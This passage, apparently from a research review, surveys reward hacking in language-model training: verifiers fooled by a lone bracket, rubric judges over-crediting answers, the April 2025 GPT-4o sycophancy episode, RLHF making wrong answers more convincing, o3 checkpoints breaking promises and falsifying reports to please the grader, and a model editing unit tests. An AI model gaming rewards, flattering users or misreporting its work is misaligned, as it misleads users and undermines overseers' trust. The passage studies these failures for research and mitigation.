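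exposure = responses per step × share of responses showing the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts

Suppose that 4% of a model's responses are a lone "{" and that each step uses 256 responses. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems in the new tests, so it would accept about 6.5 of these responses per step, which is the pattern's exposure. The untuned version accepted it on 13%, for an exposure of 1.3. In the main experiment, no pattern that started with an exposure below 1.92 took over.

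Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against these two verifiers and five others, and they measured correctness with a hidden rule-based checker rather than an AI model. On hard problems, the model exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the untuned one in one of three, although the fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers. The model never exploited the small version of xVerify. In all 12 runs with an exploit, the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The verifier accepted that pattern more often than any other in only 6 of those runs.

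The researchers had to plant the patterns to get these results. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns they studied, so they first fine-tuned the model on data in which about a quarter of the examples were worthless answers. Six further runs gave the same result with two patterns at a time and only 3% to 3.8% worthless answers. Three runs with no planted patterns produced no exploit in 300 steps. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, exploits appeared without planting, but they used batches of 8,192 responses instead of 256 and trained for longer, so a rare response had many more chances to appear and earn a reward.

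Exploits became common only on hard problems. GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group, so a rewarded response has a larger advantage when fewer of the others are rewarded. Early in training, the verifiers accepted about two thirds of all responses on easy problems, mostly because they were correct, and an accepted exploit had an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. On hard problems, they accepted about a fifth, and an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. A developer who tests a verifier only on problems that the model can already solve could easily miss this risk.

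Blocking one exploit may delay exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern that had taken over in the original runs. Another pattern replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes a more successful fix. An agent in training learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to pass actions that should have failed. Adding a style check stopped this, at least in the experiments that followed.

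### Rubrics: written criteria and a learned judge

For open-ended questions, which have no reference answer for a verifier to check against, many developers now use a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt, such as "lists at least three symptoms". A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and third, its reward is 0.7. A rubric reward is part hand-written, since anyone can read the criteria and weights, and part learned, since a model decides whether the response meets the criteria.

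Either part can go wrong. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others, and kept everything else the same. For reference, they used a panel of three stronger models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

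To track the judge's mistakes, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training iterations apart and looked at criteria that the judge now credited but hadn't credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
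|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% at first, rising to 65% | 63% at first, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the model's apparent new gains were not real, in the panel's view. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise, so the problem was not limited to the smallest model.

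The level of this rate is harder to interpret than its trend. A judge with a fixed error rate will wrongly credit some criteria at any checkpoint, even if the model has learned nothing, so the flat 15–21% under the strong judge may be ordinary error rather than exploitation. The rate can also rise because real progress slows. If 40 of 100 new credits are wrong at first and 40 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of wrong credits stays the same.

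Other measurements make exploitation the more likely explanation for the rise. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept growing, while the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The team also tested the medical models on HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written criteria, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, a loss of about 19% of the gain (the paper reports 25%). With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and then levelled off. Training with the weak judge did improve the model, and the model kept most of that gain. The main problem was that training stopped helping halfway through while the training reward continued to rise.

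*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a larger decline with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and the same weak judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score. On difficult medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31% near step 240 and then declined, while the weak judge's score rose to 72%. On scientific questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak of 67.5%. The researchers point out that a constant bias in either judge could shift its curve but couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises, though they acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy's writing changes could.

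### How judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. They had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each mistake and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three types emerged, in similar proportions:

- The judge gives full credit for part of a requirement (36%). For example, the criterion asks for a treatment and its main risk, and the response gives only the treatment.
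- The judge credits something that the response only implies (35%), such as a reason that a knowledgeable reader could fill in.
- The judge accepts something related to what the criterion asks for (29%), such as the right general topic without the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one. The proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges and both subjects, and they barely changed during training. These mistakes are much subtler than accepting a lone bracket, and a person skimming the responses might well make them too.

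Another approach is to plant one known flaw in a judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a rubric reward for one of four features: particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the response itself. (The last two are related to sycophancy.) They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on two datasets. In six of the eight combinations of bonus and dataset, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

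This took between 68 and 478 steps. Features that already tended to appear in good responses spread fastest, apparently because rewarding those responses also reinforced the features. Self-praise did the most damage but was among the slowest to spread, so a short test run could miss it. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for the model trained without any bonus and 42.8 before training.

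### A check that needs no second judge

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign inside the trained model. Their self-internalisation gap measures how much the model's answers still depend on seeing the rubric. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then compute how probable the same model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

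gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If these averages are −0.8 and −0.5, the gap is −0.3. With enough samples, the gap is zero or negative, and its size is a per-token KL divergence between the two ways of answering. A gap near zero means the model answers much the same with or without the rubric in view, which is roughly the goal of training.

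In all four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak judges, the gap stopped closing midway through training and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training judge's own score was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it was no help in deciding when to stop. Across three model sizes, stopping at the best gap would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its peak, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward. Stopping late therefore did fairly little harm in these runs.

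The measure works only if the answers written with the rubric are good. The panel rated them as good. In medicine, it scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, about twice the model's best score without the rubric, even after training. But the panel was marking against that same rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the gap can close steadily while answers get worse in that respect.

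### When the rubric itself is the problem

Training with the strong judge produced just such a case. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare medical answers from before and after training. With the rubric in hand, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. Here are their average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7:

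| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This problem came from the rubrics' criteria. The judge mostly applied them correctly, so a better judge wouldn't have prevented it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things a response should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to things it should avoid, such as errors. It is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than every way the answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

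The ratings probably overstate the loss of accuracy. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contain" criteria made more false claims because they made more claims overall, and the share that were false was no higher. The instructions for rating without the rubric defined factual correctness by the number of errors, so a long answer would score worse than a short one with the same number of errors per sentence. The instructions also told the judges to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes. That preference is reasonable in medicine, but it helped the original model.

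On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The trained model improved considerably by HealthBench's own criteria, which put 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid. Whether training appears to have helped therefore depends on whether the judge has a rubric written by doctors, and nobody asked doctors or patients to compare the answers.

The panel also has weaknesses. When the researchers compared its members with human experts on roughly 3,000 medical and 3,000 scientific judgements, the members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement. The strong training judge scored 80 and the weak one 75 to 76. By this measure, the strong judge is as good as the panel's members, so the panel isn't necessarily right when the two disagree. Using three models from different companies helps less than it might seem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges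 made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

### How rules and learned judges differ

A hand-written checker fails in cases its author didn't foresee. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a model sees descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to find the rule that separates them, for instance that eastbound trains carry a red car. The checker tested only whether the answer sorted those trains correctly, so some models passed by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. GPT-5-mini did this more often at higher reasoning effort: 0 times at low, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

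A small change to the checker fixed the flaw by renaming the trains before checking the answer. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of train names doesn't. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a model, one with each checker. The copy trained with the original checker increasingly relied on lists, while the other hardly used them. Anyone who thought of the flaw could have seen it in the original checker's code.

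A learned judge can have gaps of this kind too, as the rubrics did. It can also fail on cases that its developers did foresee, because it generalises wrongly from its training. Huang and colleagues told the untuned verifier in its prompt to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. In their tests it accepted random strings 21% of the time anyway. This has no equally simple repair, since more training on random strings may leave the next kind of nonsense untouched. (Their fine-tuned verifier had no such instruction in its prompt, so the comparison between the two verifiers reflects more than the fine-tuning.)

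A learned judge is not necessarily the riskier choice. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly. To explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, a model with 4 billion parameters had to cite the features of the situation that mattered. Because there were only 124,416 possible situations, the program could work out which features determined each decision.

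One hand-written reward checked whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In two runs, the average number of features it cited rose to 7.5 and 8.6 out of ten, and one explanation cited eight where only three mattered. The reward ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.87. Another hand-written reward checked only whether the model had named the right decision. The model nearly always named it correctly, so it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

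Training with a language model as judge did no measurable harm. But this judge only had to identify which features an explanation cited, and code then calculated the score exactly from those features.

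## When human approval is the wrong target

A reward model can predict people's approval correctly and still steer a language model towards worse responses, because people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, for example, labellers preferred copied summaries. Rubrics that leave out conciseness cause a similar problem even when the judge applies them correctly.

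*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether a response is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and the score of a model trained to imitate those ratings. More labels and a larger reward model bring the learned score closer to the ratings, but they don't make the ratings more accurate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

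In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with a user's false belief. OpenAI explained the episode in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

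OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's responses. A new signal can change the result even if the existing ones stay the same. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while the users' reward gives them 1 and 3. If the total is a weighted average, the honest answer wins as long as the users' reward has less than a third of the weight, and the flattering answer wins above that. (These numbers are invented, since neither post gives the real weights.)

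Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test that gave the new version to a small share of users. Such tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired responses, and usage. The A/B test therefore measured approval, partly with the same kind of data used for the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal a flaw that users liked.

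Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision. The newsletter Interconnects commented sympathetically that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky".

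OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI was much less certain about the cause than about these events. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but may have increased sycophancy in combination. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In the earlier post, OpenAI had been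 less cautious, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. To establish the cause, OpenAI could have trained the same update with and without the new reward, but neither post reports such a comparison.

### Changing only the weight on approval

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a response with a heart. The model predicted this form of approval very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

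The team then trained three copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. Users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so the larger gain is about three more hearts per ten thousand messages.

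Approval did rise, but both versions trained with the heart reward scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the version without it, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The tone also became more bubbly. Users often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and with strong optimisation the model learned to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues measured the losses in helpfulness and safety with learned reward models, so the size of those losses is uncertain. They considered the lower weight a reasonable balance.

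### How a mild preference for agreement grows

Before the GPT-4o episode, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had asked in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* whether preference data favour agreement. They found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

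The researchers then had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, and used these features to predict which response people preferred. The predictions were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

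Even a small preference can have a large effect after steering. Suppose half of a base model's responses agree with a user's false belief and half correct it, and raters choose agreement over correction 60% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives agreement a lead of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In the tilted distribution, the odds of agreement are

odds after steering = odds before steering × exp(0.41/λ)

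so 60% of responses agree at λ = 1, 69% at λ = 0.5 and 98% at λ = 0.1. The reward model makes no error here, and a million more labels would only measure the 0.41 more precisely.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Steering increases sycophancy if agreement is positively correlated with exp(r/λ) under the base model. This is the covariance condition that Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived for quality, with agreement in place of quality. When steering is weak, the condition is that agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

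A majority preference for agreement isn't enough to meet the condition. Suppose nine out of ten corrections each win 45% of comparisons against agreement, while the tenth wins 99%. Raters usually prefer agreement, but at λ = 1 its share of the output falls from 50% to 9% because the tenth correction has a much higher reward. Whether approval leads to sycophancy therefore depends partly on how well the base model can disagree.

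Sharma and colleagues found something similar with 266 common misconceptions. They prompted a language model to write persuasive answers that endorsed each one, and used best-of-n with 4,096 samples to make these answers more convincing. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People who had no internet access and could not check the facts also preferred the explained corrections overall, but less reliably on harder misconceptions.

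To measure how often public reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts that contained one. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on these prompts as n grew and reduced it on the rest.

The direction can also vary with the base model, which may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results. One of their tests measured how often a model repeats a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. Best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model made this less common, but it became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was present before that stage, so the reward can't have been the only cause.

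*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) supports this with results from 13 open models from five families, examined at successive stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. Post-training includes imitating example responses as well as training on preferences, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of approval. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

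### What flattering advice does to people

If sycophantic answers were merely pleasant, a preference for them would do little harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured both people's approval and the effect of the advice, in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people read about a conflict in which a Reddit community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, followed by an AI response that either took the narrator's side or did not. In the other, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how the sycophantic version changed their average ratings compared with the other version:

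| Rating | Conflict on the page | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained to predict their quality ratings correctly would learn to favour that version.

The harm is harder to establish than the preference. Willingness to apologise is a good outcome only for someone who has done something wrong, and nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. The experiments also measured people's intentions, not what they later did. Still, asking people was unusual in this field. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and concluded that they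 don't evaluate how people perceive it.

### Convincing without being correct

People can also approve of an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen and colleagues tested this on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and a person had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, people had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Reinforcement learning barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved of their output more often and accepted more of the wrong answers:

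| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest unit tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues chose the hand-written programming reward because people tended to judge programs by running a few simple tests. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's ratings and another's, and 0.49 between human ratings and the full set of tests. A simple rule can thus closely imitate people's approval, including what they overlook. When the team trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

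A later reanalysis cast serious doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 each. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding plausible.

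When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and added step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with people. They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut, and that a limit of 384 tokens per program may have encouraged the dense code that people found hard to check.

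The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, though they had other aids. The reanalysis makes the reading experiment poor evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would normally give both models the text. But the people in the final test did have the story, and they still accepted about 70% of the wrong answers. The experiment shows that a model rewarded for plausibility can become more convincing to people as well as to its reward model, which matters most where raters can't check the facts.

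### Learning to follow the grader

In the cases so far, training made particular habits more common, such as agreeing or sounding confident. A model might also learn the more general habit of doing whatever its grader rewards. Developers can't distinguish such a model from one that follows their intentions while the grader rewards what they want, because both behave the same way.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated these possibilities by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points of one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each version, they proceeded as follows:

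1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

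The documents never showed an AI model acting on anyone's preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The opposing party was necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned one party's preference often inferred that others wanted the same. The measure was

gap = log-odds of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − log-odds when the preferences are reversed

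A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The researchers began with coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late versions. The gap changed much less for pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

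They then tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
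| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. In some transcripts, the late version wrote in its reasoning that the leadership wanted honesty, and then chose what the grader would pass.

The method also identified models known to exploit their rewards. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on coding tasks until it learned to pass by editing the unit tests. In short Python tasks, the share of the trained model's programs that used a given style changed by 86 percentage points depending on whether the grader preferred that style, compared with 33 for the original model. The trained model's reward came from unit tests, so a hand-written reward can also teach a model to follow the grader.

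The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run of an older model, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues did not test the finished o3, which had safety training. But if the finding holds more widely, correcting the reward would solve less than it seems to. For example, a developer who stops rewarding flattery may get a model that avoids flattery only where it expects the grader to check.

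### Why developers still rely on approval

For many requests, such as advice on comforting a friend, nobody can write a rule or an answer key, and people's reactions are still the best available evidence of whether a response helped. The studies above partly support relying on these reactions, since people preferred truthful responses, other things being equal, and usually preferred a good correction to a flattering error. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. People also exposed the fault in GPT-4o, first through testers' unease and then through feedback after release.

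It matters whose approval developers collect. Han and colleagues argue for using the reactions of real users, because paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share users' priorities. Chandna and colleagues are more worried about relying on users. They accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that Wen and colleagues showed the same for standard training on annotators' judgements. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that people who rate answers to their own questions may share the misconceptions in those questions and so favour answers that repeat them, which could explain a difference between users and annotators.

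After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues note that long-term measures, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, are harder to predict from a single response. Counting returning users could also reward flattery, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped would come closer to measuring quality, but it would produce far fewer labels than a thumbs-up button.

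## Ways to limit and detect over-optimisation

Developers can limit over-optimisation by steering less, by making the reward harder to exploit, or by noticing early that the score no longer tracks quality. To test these measures, researchers need to know true quality, and most have used a gold model or an answer check as a stand-in. So, as with the steering methods, a fix that works against the errors of a small proxy in an experiment may not work against the errors of a reward model trained on people's judgements.

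### Choosing how strongly to steer

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues calculate where true quality peaks for best-of-n and similar methods. They replace each learned score with its percentile u among the base model's responses, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n returns a response at percentile u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 samples must all score lower. If q(u) is the average true reward of responses at percentile u, the average true reward of best-of-n is

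Q(n) = ∫ q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. Raising n moves the weight towards u = 1, so if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them, Q eventually falls.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the true reward changes direction at most once as steering gets stronger, so it could keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The theorem covers best-of-n, the variant with a Poisson number of samples, and a broad class of other methods.

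They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are ranked by learned score, and the true reward is 0 in the bottom half, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.99th, and 1 above that. Best-of-n then has an average true reward of 0.93 at n = 6, 0.05 at n = 460 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so the average rises, falls and rises again. For best-of-n, the average true reward Q can change direction no more often than q, the true reward at each percentile of the learned score. A single peak is therefore guaranteed only if the true reward rises and then falls once as the learned score increases.

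Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the n at which the slope of Q is zero:

∫ q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

In the earlier example with flattering nonsense, Q(n) = 3 · 0.999ⁿ − 0.6ⁿ − 2, which is highest at n = 10. HedgeTune can also tune the softer version of best-of-n, which draws one of the n responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be drawn. The best strength for this method is where percentile and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses it returns.

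All of this requires knowing q, so HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of responses. Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration and suggest scoring the sample with a language model, or with a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. Any scoring mistakes then affect the chosen strength, which also depends on the sample. If a sample from the nonsense example happened to contain no nonsense, HedgeTune would find no peak.

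In one of two tests of the softer method, the team took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and constructed the true reward themselves. They set it equal to the learned score except near the top, where it fell as the learned score rose. When this affected the top 5% of responses, the softer method at its best strength achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

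The second test used trained proxies with 44 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of responses, and the team added 25% label noise in some runs. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When the gold score rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best strength was zero, which leaves the base model unchanged. In both tests the team had a true score for every response, which a developer steering towards helpfulness would not have.

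*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also tested the softer method on models that control robots, using 75 candidate actions and two kinds of error in the dynamics. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 48.7% to 53.0% under one kind of error and from 47.8% to 52.2% under the other. These gains are modest, and no single strength gave both the fewest safety violations and the most safe completions under every kind of error.

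Developers can add a KL penalty to limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Steering less gives up good responses along with bad ones. An alternative is to lower the score only of responses that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n, using the principle of pessimism, which means acting on a cautious estimate when the reward is uncertain. They measure uncertainty as follows:

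1. They run ordinary responses from the base model through the reward model and record its activations at one layer, T(x, y).
2. They train a small network, P(x, y), to predict those activations.
3. For a new response, they measure the prediction error, which tends to be small for familiar text and large for unfamiliar text.
4. They choose the response with the highest value of r(x, y) − c · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖², where c sets the strength of the penalty.

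The training responses need no labels. To test the method, the team used Llama 3.2 3B and an open reward model called OASST, with up to 512 samples per problem. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then also applied it to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

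| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline. But using the penalty alone, which means choosing the most familiar response regardless of reward, gave better results than the reward model on all three sets. On the two harder sets, adding the reward model to the penalty made the results worse. The penalty's benefit therefore partly reflects how poorly this reward model suited these tasks, and a better one might have gained less from the penalty.

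Some of the improvement may also come from formatting. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. BIG-Bench Hard includes many multiple-choice questions, so an accuracy of 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that many selected responses did not give an answer in a form the grader could parse. A penalty on unfamiliar text would fix that even if it did not select for better reasoning.

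The predictor has to be accurate, but not too accurate. Larger predictors cut the prediction error by about half, but their accuracy at n = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones. Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also learned to predict unfamiliar text. They prove that pessimism beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting with linear rewards. In practice, pessimism also penalises excellent but unusual responses, and choosing c well requires some responses whose true quality is known.

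### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three ways of combining their scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose five reward models score three responses:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
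|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5 from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
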